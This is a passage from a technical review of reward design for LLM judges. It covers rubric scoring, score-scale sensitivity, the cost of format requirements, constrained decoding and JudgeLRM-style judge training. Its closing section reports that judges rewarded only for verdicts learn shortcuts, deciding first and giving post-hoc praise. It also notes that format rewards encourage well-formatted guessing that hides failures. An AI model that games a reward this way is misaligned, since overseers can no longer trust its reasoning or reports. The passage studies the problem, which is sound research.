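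The rubric helped the 7B judge most, by 4.7 points, and hardly helped the 14B judge. Gunjal and colleagues also claim that rubrics make the choice of judge matter less. The evidence here is thin, since the gap between the best and worst policy shrank only from 3.4 points to 2.9. *Judging the Judges* addresses dependence on a single judge differently, by using an ensemble of judges to produce the training reward.

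### Partial credit for each criterion

A yes-or-no verdict treats a feeble answer to an objection like no answer at all, or like a complete one. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, let the judge award any part of a criterion's weight. Code adds up the awards and divides by the total weight. Since each criterion's scale ends at its own weight, a wide scale can't dominate unless the rubric's author gave it a large weight. For the essay, the judge's JSON might be:

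```
{"scores": {"position": 5, "objection": 1, "reasons": 2},
 "total": 8, "max_total": 10,
 "reasoning": "Raises deliveries but barely deals with them."}
```

The reward is now 0.8. The judge's total isn't needed because code can add the scores, but a total that doesn't match them would be a useful warning. The judge, gpt-oss-20b, gives its explanation after the scores, but it can still reason in a trace first.

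Bhattarai and colleagues also argue that splitting a judgment into criteria reduces noise. If the errors in the criterion scores are independent and equally large on each criterion's own 0-to-1 scale, the variance of the reward's error falls by a factor of

(Σwⱼ)² / Σwⱼ²

With weights of 5, 3 and 2, this is 100/38, or about 2.6, compared with 3 for three equal weights. But a judge that misreads an essay will probably misjudge several criteria in the same direction, especially if it scores them all in one reply, and averaging doesn't remove those errors.

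The team at Los Alamos National Laboratory generated about 100,000 questions from scientific and technical documents, each with a rubric of 5 to 10 criteria. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, received only the question, while the judge also received the source passage. On held-out questions, the policy trained with GRPO got 71.7% of the available reward, compared with 26.1% for the untrained model and 41.8% for a model fine-tuned on example answers.

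The same judge supplied the rewards in training and in this test, so the policy may partly have learned the judge's preferences. Tests that didn't use the judge showed smaller gains. Accuracy rose from 25.2% to 33.9% on the main GPQA set and from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA-Diamond. Both starting scores are about what random guessing among four options would give. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, accuracy rose by 0.9 and 2.8 points, respectively. All these results come from a single training run.

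The system gives zero reward when a verdict doesn't parse, which has the risks described earlier of treating a judge's error as a bad response. Zero rewards became rarer during training, but the decline is hard to interpret because a zero can come from either a worthless answer or unreadable JSON. The experiment also has no run that uses a single overall score as the reward, so its case for scoring each criterion separately rests on the theoretical argument. The Scale AI comparison favours the overall score.

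### Does the same score mean the same thing on every scale?

Mapping the ends of each scale to 0 and 1 makes scores comparable only if the judge uses the scales the same way. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* by having GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, with the rest of the prompt fixed. The judge had no rubric and returned only a number, which the team mapped to a 0–100 range.

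Across six benchmarks, 14.2% of these mapped scores differed by more than 10 points from the score for the same answer on a 0–5 scale, and 5.7% differed by more than 20. Rounding to whole numbers on the 0–5 scale could explain a difference of up to 10 points, but no more. The effect was larger on tasks that leave more to the judge's discretion. The table gives results for Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, and IFEval, a test of following instructions:

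| Scale | Mean, Arena-Hard | Mean, IFEval | Moved by over 10 points, Arena-Hard | Moved by over 10 points, IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | reference | reference |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 6.2% | 20.0% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 6.6% | 24.2% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 23.4% | 32.2% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 28.8% | 36.4% |

A scale from 0.74 to 1.48 is an unlikely choice for grading essays, but odd scales like this help to explain what goes wrong. The judge seems to favour familiar numbers over the exact end of the scale. On a scale from 6 to 7, it gave the top score in 77.9% of cases. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common score was still 7, in 58.5% of cases, although a 7 maps to 100 on the first scale and only 80 on the second.

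Some judges are far more sensitive to the scale than others. On science and mathematics questions, Kim and colleagues compared scores on the 0–5 scale with scores on the 0.74–1.48 scale. The share of scores that moved by more than 10 points was 5.3% for Qwen3.7-Plus, 25.0% for GPT-4o-mini, 51.1% for gpt-oss-20b and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-20b were the judges in the Scale AI and Los Alamos experiments, though neither experiment used a scale as awkward as 0.74–1.48.

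The team ranked eight models by average score on two benchmarks, and the order was the same on all six scales they tried. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but less so for GRPO, which compares a handful of individual responses to one prompt. On the 0–5 scale, GPT-5-mini gave the top score in 78.9% of cases. If that rate applied independently to each response in a group of eight, all eight would tie at the top about 15% of the time, and the policy would learn nothing from those groups. Responses to the same prompt tend to be similar, so the real share would probably be higher. On a scale from 0.74 to 8.74, only 25.6% of scores were at the top, but more widely spread scores aren't necessarily more accurate.

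Telling the judge what the ends of the scale mean helps. When the prompt reserved the maximum for a perfect answer and the minimum for a completely wrong one, the share of scores on the 6.2–7.2 scale that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2% on a mathematics benchmark. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because "perfect" is harder to define for an open-ended request. Kim and colleagues leave open whether scoring with a rubric is equally sensitive. A rubric that describes what each score means might well reduce the problem, and yes-or-no verdicts avoid numerical scales.

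A shared tag standardises where the parser finds the score, but not what the score means. Rescaled to between 0 and 1, `<score>7</score>` becomes a reward of 0.67 on a scale from 1 to 10, 0.8 on one from 6.2 to 7.2, and 1 on one from 6 to 7. A system that uses one parser for many rubrics should therefore store the ends of the scale with each rubric and tell the judge what each end means. Even then, an average reward of 0.7 on one rubric and 0.8 on another doesn't show that the policy is better at the second task.

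## What format requirements cost in accuracy: the Format Tax experiments

The scale a judge has to use can change its scores. A required format could do more harm by making the judge reason worse, as several experiments suggest it does to models solving problems. The format tax is a model's accuracy when it answers freely minus its accuracy when it must follow a format.

### The 2024 finding

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on solving school arithmetic problems, joining the last letters of several words and keeping track of shuffled objects. The models answered either in ordinary prose or in a structured format with separate fields for the reasoning and the answer. Another language model extracted the answers to minimize the effect of parsing errors on the comparison.

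Accuracy often fell, sometimes steeply. The table shows the percentage of arithmetic problems that four of the models solved. "Free" means the prompt named the format but left the fields open, and "fixed" means it also prescribed the fields.

| Model | Prose | JSON, free | JSON, fixed | XML, free | XML, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3 | 89.7 | 89.2 | 89.3 | 88.2 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5 | 87.0 | 23.4 | 87.0 | 79.8 |
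| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0 | 74.7 | 49.3 | 60.5 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1 | 64.7 | 48.9 | 65.1 | 56.7 |

The 23.4 for Claude 3 Haiku may partly reflect parsing failures, because about 60% of its JSON replies on this test didn't parse, and the extracting model may not have recovered the answers from all of them. Parsing failures can't explain the drop for GPT-3.5 Turbo, because almost all of its JSON replies parsed.

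The team read the replies and found one cause of the lower accuracy. In JSON mode, an API setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply on the letter task, so it answered without working anything out first. A developer can avoid this problem by putting the reasoning field first.

Formats did less harm when the models had to choose from a list. JSON mode clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash pick the right diagnosis from 49 diseases, perhaps because it ruled out answers that weren't on the list. Choosing a score from 1 to 10 is a somewhat similar task, since it also has a fixed set of options.

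### How constrained decoding works

JSON mode relies on constrained decoding, as far as Tam and colleagues could tell. At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability to zero for tokens that would break the format, and scales up the other tokens' probabilities until they add up to 1. As Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick write in *The Format Tax* (2026),

p_GCD(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁, G) ∝ p(xₜ | x₁…xₜ₋₁) · 1[xₜ valid under G]

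Here xₜ is the next token, x₁…xₜ₋₁ is the text so far, and G is the grammar (the formal rules of the format). The last factor is 1 if the grammar allows the token and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a judge has just written `<score>` and would continue with 7 (probability 0.5), 8 (0.3) or "high" (0.2). If the grammar allows only numbers, the probabilities become 0.625 for 7 and 0.375 for 8.

This masking works one token at a time, which can distort the result. Suppose a judge starts its score with an 8 in 60% of cases and a 7 in 40%. It always closes the tag after a 7, but after an 8 it closes the tag only 10% of the time and otherwise goes on to write "8-9". Without masking, 40% of its replies contain a valid 7 and 6% a valid 8, so 8s make up 13% of the valid scores. With masking, the judge can't write "8-9", so 8s make up 60%.

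Researchers have developed several methods to correct this bias, on the assumption that it causes most of the lost accuracy. (In this example the bias is arguably an improvement, since the judge did lean towards 8.)

### The request costs more than the decoder

Lee and colleagues tested that assumption on six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four closed models available only through an API. The three reasoning tasks were 500 competition mathematics problems (MATH-500), 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and 500 logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). The fourth task was a set of 500 writing assignments.

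The models answered each question without a required format and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For each format, the team compared a prompt that only requested the format with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. The difference in accuracy between free-form and prompt-only answers measures the effect of requesting the format, and the difference between prompt-only and constrained answers measures the effect of the decoder.

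On the reasoning tasks, an answer counted as correct even if the reply broke the format. A rule-based scorer first measured the tax on MATH-500 at 10.1 points, but it missed correct answers in unfamiliar markup. When an LLM compared the answers instead, the measured tax fell to 6.6 points.

The experiments on open-weight models covered 144 combinations of model, reasoning task, format and decoding method. Accuracy fell significantly in 72 of them and rose significantly in 4. If formats had no effect, chance would produce three or four significant gains in 144 tests, so the gains may mean little, but chance can't account for 72 losses. Of the losses, 40 were on the mathematics problems, 26 on the puzzles and 6 on the science questions, where the smaller number of questions makes a loss harder to detect.

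Requesting the format alone lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Better constrained decoding can therefore recover only a small part of the loss.

Models seem to cut their working short when they have to follow a format, which may help explain the loss in accuracy. The structured reply was shorter than the free one in 71% of comparisons, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Correct answers turned into wrong ones most often where the format had shortened or lengthened the reply the most.

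Most of the closed models didn't have this problem. Without constrained decoding, a required format raised average accuracy by 1.2 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 2.5 points each for Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points.

In one extreme case, using constrained decoding to enforce XML cut GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on MATH-500 from 88.9% to 29.5%. The model filled the answer tags with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had trained the model for structured output in JSON and that the training didn't carry over to other formats. Anyone who enforces score tags on a judge should check for this failure, because a parser that looks only for valid XML would miss it.

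### What the XML format cost

One might expect two tags around free prose to cost less than a full schema. But the XML format in *The Format Tax* was already about that simple:

```
<response>
<reasoning>...</reasoning>
<answer>...</answer>
</response>
```

Apart from the outer pair of tags and the word "answer", this is the format of a tagged judgment. The grammar in the paper's appendix allows any text between the inner tags except angle brackets, and nothing outside the outer pair. The table shows accuracy in percent for free answers and the change in points with XML, averaged over the three reasoning tasks:

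| Model | Free answers | XML requested | XML enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −7.1 | −8.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −5.3 | −7.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | 0.0 | −5.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −5.6 | −9.9 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −4.7 | −7.6 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −2.3 | −2.7 |

On average, requesting a format lowered accuracy by about 4 points, and constrained decoding lowered it by nearly 3 more. The effect varied widely between prompts. Nemotron's accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 44.9 points when the XML prompt contained examples but no grammar, and rose by 3.7 when it contained both.

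On MATH-500, enforcement lowered accuracy by another 4 to 8 points for five of the six models. The ban on angle brackets may explain some of this loss, since it prevents a model from writing "x < 3". But it can't be the whole explanation, because four models also lost accuracy when the decoder enforced JSON, which allows angle brackets. The ban could help a judge that grades essays, because it would stop the judge from copying `<score>10</score>` from an essay into its reasoning.

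Enforcement also raised the share of valid XML replies from 60.7% to 97.0%. A system that rejects every malformed reply would lose far more from the 39% of replies that are invalid without enforcement than from a 3-point drop in accuracy. A parser that needs only one pair of score tags should reject fewer replies, which makes enforcement less attractive.

### A shortage of capacity?

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that the format tax depends on a model's spare capacity. In Fan's view, keeping track of brackets, fields and quotation marks competes with reasoning for capacity, so a format lowers accuracy a little on easy problems and a lot on problems near the model's limits.

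The experiment also deals with a weakness of earlier comparisons. A prompt that requires a format is usually longer and more demanding than one that doesn't, so either difference could lower accuracy. Fan's JSON prompt had 1,774 characters and required a restatement of the problem, a list of known values, a strategy, verified steps and more. A "detailed prose" prompt asked for the same content under plain headings. The baseline prompt only told the model to think step by step. On 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH dataset, accuracy in percent was:

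| Model | Step by step | Detailed prose | JSON | XML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 89.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7 | 80.7 | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 56.2 | not reported | 44.0 | 43.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3 | 53.7 | 34.3 | 34.3 |

The extra demands lowered Haiku's accuracy by 8 points, and the JSON format lowered it by another 28. Much of that loss occurred because 49% of Haiku's JSON replies ran into the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, its accuracy rose to 84.0%. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and still lost 28 points, which is better evidence that formatting competes with reasoning.

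Fan then varied the schema. The version closest to reasoning and score tags had one field for reasoning and one for the answer. None of the four models lost a full percentage point with it, and Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for the step-by-step prompt in the same set of runs. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that Haiku 4.5 loses no accuracy with a simple format. With a schema that had no reasoning field, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%.

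The evidence on strong models is less reliable. When Fan later repeated the test of Sonnet with the full JSON schema, accuracy was 60% and 63% instead of 93%, while the other conditions Fan rechecked stayed stable. Fan attributes this to changes in Anthropic's API, but a drop only in the heaviest format is also what a format tax would produce. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 5.3 points on competition problems under JSON, but that is seven problems out of 133 and could be chance.

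Fan also cites Yuan and colleagues (2026), who used causal inference and found that the output format had no effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. This suggests that the effects earlier studies attributed to format came from other changes in the prompt. In Fan's own experiments on easy arithmetic, no format made a significant difference either. But a null result on easy tasks doesn't rule out a loss of accuracy on harder ones, and the detailed-prose control suggests there is one.

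The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is smaller than the titles suggest. A heavy schema can hurt even a good closed model on hard problems. When the format had just two fields or two tags, the closed models in both studies mostly lost no accuracy, whereas smaller open-weight models, which many developers would use as cheap judges, typically lost several points.

### Reason first, format afterwards

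If formatting interferes with reasoning, the obvious remedy is to separate them. In two-pass formatting, the model first answers the question from a prompt that doesn't mention a format, then converts its answer to the required format in a second call. A judge would assess the essay in writing in the first call and put the score in tags in the second.

Averaged over Lee and colleagues' open-weight models and reasoning tasks, structured answers from a single pass were about 5 points less accurate than free-form answers, while two-pass answers were about 2 points more accurate. The 2-point gain needn't mean better reasoning, because the second pass probably also clarified answers that the first had left unclear.

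Thinking mode has a similar effect, because the trace comes before the required format. With thinking on, requiring a format lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by at most about 3 points on any reasoning task, compared with free-form answers that also followed a trace. But thinking is less dependable than a second pass: it significantly lowered accuracy relative to single-pass answers without thinking in 11 of 72 comparisons, while the second pass did so in only 2.

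Thinking also failed to help with writing. Writing in LaTeX lowered prose quality by 4 to 16 points for the five models with reported results, even though the team removed the markup before grading. Only the second pass recovered much of the loss.

Fan tried a version with a single prompt that asked the model to solve the problem in plain language and then convert the solution to JSON. This recovered about 80% of the loss for Haiku and 87% for GPT-4o-mini. The prompt also asked for a much simpler JSON object than the full schema required, which may explain some of the recovery.

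A developer can still use constrained decoding for the last step. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking can't make the right answer less likely if the reasoning is already fixed and the format allows that answer. With *x* as the prompt, *R* as the reasoning and *Y*\* as the right answer, the probability under masking is

P_C(Y* | x, R) = P(Y* | x, R) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Z_T)

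where Zₜ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step *t* of the right answer. Each Zₜ is at most 1, so the division can only raise the probability or leave it alone. In the example with 7, 8 and "high", the allowed tokens have a total probability of 0.8. If 7 is the right score, its probability rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.

In one of the Format Tax experiments, six models worked on the letter task in free prose and another model extracted the answers. Masking the extracted answers raised accuracy for all six models by 2.8 to 5.8 points.

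This doesn't contradict the losses from enforced XML. Lee and colleagues' grammar covered both the reasoning and the answer, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that the effect of constraining both is unpredictable. Nguyen and colleagues also count an answer as wrong if it can't be extracted, so part of their gain comes from more valid output.

For a judge, this suggests leaving the reasoning unconstrained and switching on the mask only after the opening score tag. A mask that allows only the numbers 1 to 10 would prevent verbal grades, intervals and off-scale scores. But it would also make a judge that had refused or misunderstood the task output a number, and the system would no longer detect the failure.

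### Whether judges pay the tax

These experiments all measured how well models solve problems or write, not how well they grade. No published experiment seems to keep the judge, rubric and responses the same and change only whether the verdict must be in tags.

The closest evidence is in *AgentJudgeBench* by Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), where judges scored plans for using software tools and code computed the reference scores. When Qwen3-32B judged plans by Llama-3.3-70B, its scores were 4.8 to 6.5 points closer to the reference with a structured JSON prompt than with a free-form one. When QwQ-32B judged plans by the much smaller SmolLM3-3B, its scores with JSON were 3.9 points closer on easy requests and 2.4 points closer on medium ones, but 0.8 points further away on hard ones.

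These results are mostly the opposite of the format tax, but the structured prompt also appears to have set out a separate rubric for each aspect of the plan, which may be what helped. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, also states that XML or JSON styling has improved evaluators' accuracy, citing studies from 2023 and 2024.

Other studies of judges varied different factors. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that the same model judges differently when it must answer True or False instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. They traced this to a fragile last stage that turns the model's internal judgment into the required kind of answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges in many designs, and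 the judges were right 96.5% of the time about whether an answer matched a reference. Every design required JSON, so the study shows that judges can be accurate in JSON but can't show whether they would be more accurate without it.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) recommends that every benchmark of LLM judges enforce a schema for the verdict, because free-text verdicts cause parse failures when they hit a token limit. The argument is sound for extraction, but it doesn't show whether verdicts written to a schema are as accurate as free-text ones.

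How much accuracy a judge loses to format requirements probably depends on its task. Checking a long proof is much like solving a MATH-500 problem, so a small open-weight judge might well lose a few points. Scoring an essay is closer to the classification tasks on which Tam and colleagues found that format requirements did little harm and sometimes helped. A judge in thinking mode should lose less because it does most of its reasoning before writing the first tag.

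A loss of accuracy also needn't affect training. If tags led a judge to score every essay one point lower, GRPO would cancel the difference. Tags would harm training if they changed the order of the essays or the relative distances between their scores, and accuracy on mathematics problems doesn't measure either change.

A developer can test whether tags lower a judge's accuracy by having it grade a few hundred responses with known labels twice, once in tags and once in free prose with a second call to extract the score, and checking which scores agree better with the labels. If the tags do lower accuracy, the simplest change is to drop the reasoning tags and keep only the score tags at the end, as the Tinker instruction already does. The parser then has no closing reasoning tag to separate the verdict from anything the judge quoted while reasoning.

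## Training a judge to keep the format: JudgeLRM

A developer can also train the judge to keep its format, whereas requesting the format or enforcing it during decoding leaves the judge unchanged. *JudgeLRM* does this with reinforcement learning. Code reads the verdict from the judge's tags, and part of the reward is for using those tags correctly.

In this training, the judge is the policy that GRPO updates. It writes several judgments of the same two answers, and code computes a reward for each judgment by comparing it with reference scores.

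### The reward, term by term

The judge must reason in think tags and then score both answers from 1 to 10 in answer tags. For two essays on the car-free town centre, the verdict might be `<answer>7</answer><answer>4</answer>`, with the first essay's score in the first pair of tags. The prompt ends with the opening think tag, so the judge begins by reasoning and only has to close the tag.

If s₁ and s₂ are the judge's scores and t₁ and t₂ are the reference scores, the reward is

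r = r_format + r_relation + r_absolute + r_confidence

| Term | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Format | All tags correct and in order | 1.0 |
| | A score outside the range 1–10 | −0.5 |
| | Severe formatting errors | −1.0 |
| Relation | sgn(s₁ − s₂) = sgn(t₁ − t₂) | 2.0 |
| | Otherwise | −1.5 |
| Absolute | Both scores equal the reference scores | 1.0 |
| | Right relation, and the two errors add up to at most 2 | 0.6 |
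| | Otherwise | 0 |
| Confidence | Right relation, and a gap between the scores at least as wide as in the reference | 0.2 |
| | Otherwise | 0 |

The function sgn gives 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the first answer wins, ties or loses. The reference scores come from GPT-4, so the judge learns to reproduce another model's scores.

Suppose GPT-4 gave the two essays 8 and 4. Three possible outputs would get these rewards:

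| Judge's output | Format | Relation | Absolute | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags, scores 7 and 4 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Correct tags, scores 4 and 7 | 1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Broken format, no readable scores | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 |

*JudgeLRM* doesn't specify how to calculate the last three terms when code can't find any scores. The total is −2.5 if a missing verdict counts as a wrong preference. If those terms are left out instead, the total is −1.0, which is still the lowest of the three.

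With correct tags, a right preference gets a reward between 3.0 and 4.2, while a wrong one always gets −0.5, however narrow the miss. The confidence term sets no upper limit on the gap between the two scores. If the reference scores were 8 and 7, a verdict of 10 and 1 would still get 3.2. An exaggerated gap hardly matters for picking a winner, but could matter if a developer later used the scores as GRPO rewards.

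The format term also affects the advantages of the other judgments in the group. Suppose the judge writes four judgments: two with rewards of 3.6, one with a wrong verdict and a reward of −0.5, and one with an unreadable verdict and a reward of −2.5. Their advantages are +0.96, +0.96, −0.59 and −1.34. Without the format term, the wrong and unreadable verdicts would tie, and the advantages would be +1, +1, −1 and −1. The term therefore penalizes the unreadable verdict more, but it also reduces the penalty for the wrong one from −1 to −0.59. When every judgment in a group keeps the format, the term adds 1.0 to each reward and GRPO cancels it.

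The reward also encourages guessing. If one answer is better and the judge can't tell which, a well-formatted guess gets at least 1.25 on average, far more than a reply without scores. This training can therefore hide a judge's failures, as can a mask that allows only numbers.

### How the trained judges did

The base models were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the training data were the 100,000 comparisons in the JudgeLM dataset. For comparison, the team also put the base models through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same dataset, which trains a model to reproduce example outputs. One test set was JudgeLM's own, with 5,000 comparisons and GPT-4's labels. The other was PandaLM's, with about 1,000 comparisons that people had labelled as a win, a tie or a loss. The PandaLM results, in percent, were:

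| Judge | Agreement with people | F1 | Agreement, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.5 | 61.8 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.7 | 72.5 | 83.5 |
| JudgeLM-33B | 75.2 | 69.7 | not reported |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.0 | 59.8 | 74.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after SFT | 73.6 | 68.0 | not reported |
| JudgeLRM-3B | 77.7 | 72.1 | 82.7 |
| JudgeLRM-7B | 78.3 | 75.1 | 83.6 |

The paper's main claim is that JudgeLRM-7B beats DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model, by 2.79 points in F1, though its results table implies 2.57. F1 combines precision and recall, and is presumably averaged here over wins, ties and losses, which would give the rare ties a lot of weight. DeepSeek-R1 agreed with people slightly more often, and with ties excluded the two judges are practically level, which is still impressive for a 7B model.

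On JudgeLM's test set, JudgeLRM-7B agreed with GPT-4's labels in 83.7% of cases, compared with 82.0% for the 7B model after SFT. JudgeLM-33B, a larger judge also trained with SFT, agreed with GPT-4 in 89.0% of cases but matched people's verdicts less often than JudgeLRM-7B did.

Training also made the verdicts less sensitive to the order of the answers. JudgeLRM-7B gave the same verdict in both orders 84.5% of the time, up from 77.1% for the base model. When its verdict did change with the order, it favoured the second answer about twice as often as the first.

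Removing the absolute and confidence terms from the reward lowered the 7B judge's agreement with people from 78.3% to 75.8% and its F1 from 75.1 to 70.4. Adding a reward of 0.2 for reasoning longer than 120 tokens, with a penalty for hitting the token limit, left agreement unchanged but lowered F1 to 71.3. The team never removed the format term, so the experiment can't show whether rewarding the tags helped.

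The comparison with SFT has a different weakness. In the only SFT judge reply that the paper prints, the scores ("5,5") come before a short explanation, whereas JudgeLRM writes its reasoning before its scores. Its advantage over the SFT judge could therefore come from reinforcement learning, from reasoning before scoring, or from both.

### Where supervised fine-tuning helps less

The case for training judges to reason rests on a comparison of five categories of PandaLM questions. The team had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how much reasoning each comparison demanded, and counted a rating of 5 or more as needing reasoning. The last two columns give gains in F1 points for the 7B model:

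| Category | Comparisons needing reasoning | SFT over the base model | JudgeLRM over SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and productivity | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday utilities | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of comparisons that needed reasoning, the gain from SFT was about 4 points smaller on the fitted line, and JudgeLRM's further gain was about 2 points larger. The paper concludes that judging is a reasoning task and that SFT falls short when the reasoning is demanding.

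The last column shows a very regular pattern. The evidence about SFT is weaker, because even if there were no relationship, five categories would show one this strong about one time in six.

The ratings are also questionable, because the rater misjudged at least one comparison that it classed as easy. In this printed example, the two answers to x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0 are x = 2 and x = 0. The rater gave the comparison a 3, reasoning that checking the answers takes only basic arithmetic, and called x = 2 correct. Both answers are wrong, since substituting 2 gives −20 and substituting 0 gives −24.

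### Judges trained without a format reward

Three other projects from 2025 trained judges by reinforcement learning and left the format out of the final reward. They all compare two responses.

The judge in *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) reasons at length and then puts its choice in a box, as in `\boxed{Assistant 1}`. Its reward is +1 for the right choice and −1 otherwise. The team also trained judges on the same data to choose without reasoning. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge got 98.3% of comparisons right in the reasoning category of RewardBench, a standard test of judges, while the direct judge got 90.9%. The direct judge did better on the benchmark's difficult chat questions, with 85.1% against 81.1%.

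In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) had the judge reason in think tags before its verdict and gave a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. They also tested the effect of adding a reward for correct think tags, which *JudgeLRM* had not tested. With this added reward, the 8B judge scored slightly lower on five of six benchmarks and higher on one, and its average fell by about half a point.

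Chen, Li and colleagues' *RM-R1* (2025) uses a more elaborate format. For a chat question, the judge writes its own criteria in rubric tags, compares the responses in eval tags and ends with `<answer>[[A]]</answer>` or `<answer>[[B]]</answer>`. For a mathematics or coding question, it first solves the problem in solution tags. The reward is again +1 or −1 for the verdict. Chen and colleagues tried adding a format reward, found no significant difference and left it out. Their 7B judge built on a Qwen instruct model averaged 73.9 over three benchmarks, compared with 64.3 for JudgeLRM. That comparison comes from a competing project, but it suggests that JudgeLRM's results on PandaLM don't carry over to every test.

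Chen and colleagues think a format reward added nothing because their judges had already learned the format from example judgments before reinforcement learning began. That can't be the whole explanation, since J1 started from an ordinary instruct model without such examples. A simpler reason is that a reward for correct verdicts already depends on the format, because a judgment can't count as correct if code can't read its verdict. Liu and colleagues also found that malformed outputs became rarer during judge training.

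A separate format reward may still help a small model that starts out producing hardly any readable verdicts. If every judgment in a group fails, a reward for correct verdicts gives them all the same value, but *JudgeLRM*'s graded format reward could give a judgment with an off-scale score a different value from one with a missing tag.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A format reward trains a judge to give a verdict that code can read, but it doesn't ensure sound reasoning, because the code checks only that the think tags are there. In the example above, a judge that wrote "The second essay is much better" in its reasoning and then gave the first essay 8 and the second 4 would still get the full reward of 4.2.

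Rewarding right verdicts doesn't close this gap either. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, point out that the expected reward then depends only on how likely the judge is to reach the right verdict. If *x* is the judge's prompt, *z* its reasoning and *v*\* the right verdict, that probability is

P(*v*\* | *x*) = Σ P(*z* | *x*) · P(*v*\* | *x*, *z*)

where the sum runs over everything the judge might write as its reasoning. Reasoning affects the reward only through its effect on the verdict. Careful checking gets reinforced if it leads to more right verdicts, but so does a shortcut that leads to just as many.

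Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested judges on comparisons for which human experts had explained their preferences. They split each explanation into separate reasons. Each judge had to list its own reasons before its verdict, and another language model counted how many of the human reasons the list matched.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. The experts preferred the second of two responses for four reasons, including that the first exceeded the limit and never mentioned the product's name. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini also preferred the second response, but o3 matched three of the experts' reasons and o3-mini matched none. The smaller model favored the second response for its "Under 100 Characters" heading and its emoji, and did not check the length of the first.

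Wang and colleagues then trained judges with GRPO in two ways. In one, the reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. In the other, they multiplied this reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons matched the human ones, so a correct verdict earned 0 if none of the reasons matched.

| Judge | Human reasons matched | Reasons that only praise one response |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.1% | 17.8% |
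| Reward for the verdict only | 21.1% | 62.0% |
| Reward for verdict and reasons | 37.2% | 0.05% |

During training, both judges picked the right response about equally often. But the judge rewarded only for its verdict increasingly praised the winner without comparing it with the loser, and relied more on vague claims and style. Wang and colleagues suspect it often decided first and found reasons afterwards.

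The reasons did make a difference on new tests. A 14B judge trained with the verdict reward averaged 76.8% accuracy over two benchmarks, while one trained with the combined reward averaged 82.9%. On creative writing, a policy scored 62.0 when trained with a 30B verdict-reward judge and 69.1 when trained with a 30B combined-reward judge.

A low match isn't proof of bad reasoning, because a judge can have a good reason that the experts didn't mention. Even the best models Wang and colleagues tested matched only about 40% of the human reasons. On a separate set of creative-writing comparisons, the combined reward raised the match by only 1.4 points over the untrained judge, while the verdict reward alone lowered it by 7.1 points. Wang and colleagues also call the problem "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model that behaves well in training to protect other goals. Their experiment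 gives no evidence of such a strategy, since a judge that takes shortcuts would produce the same results.

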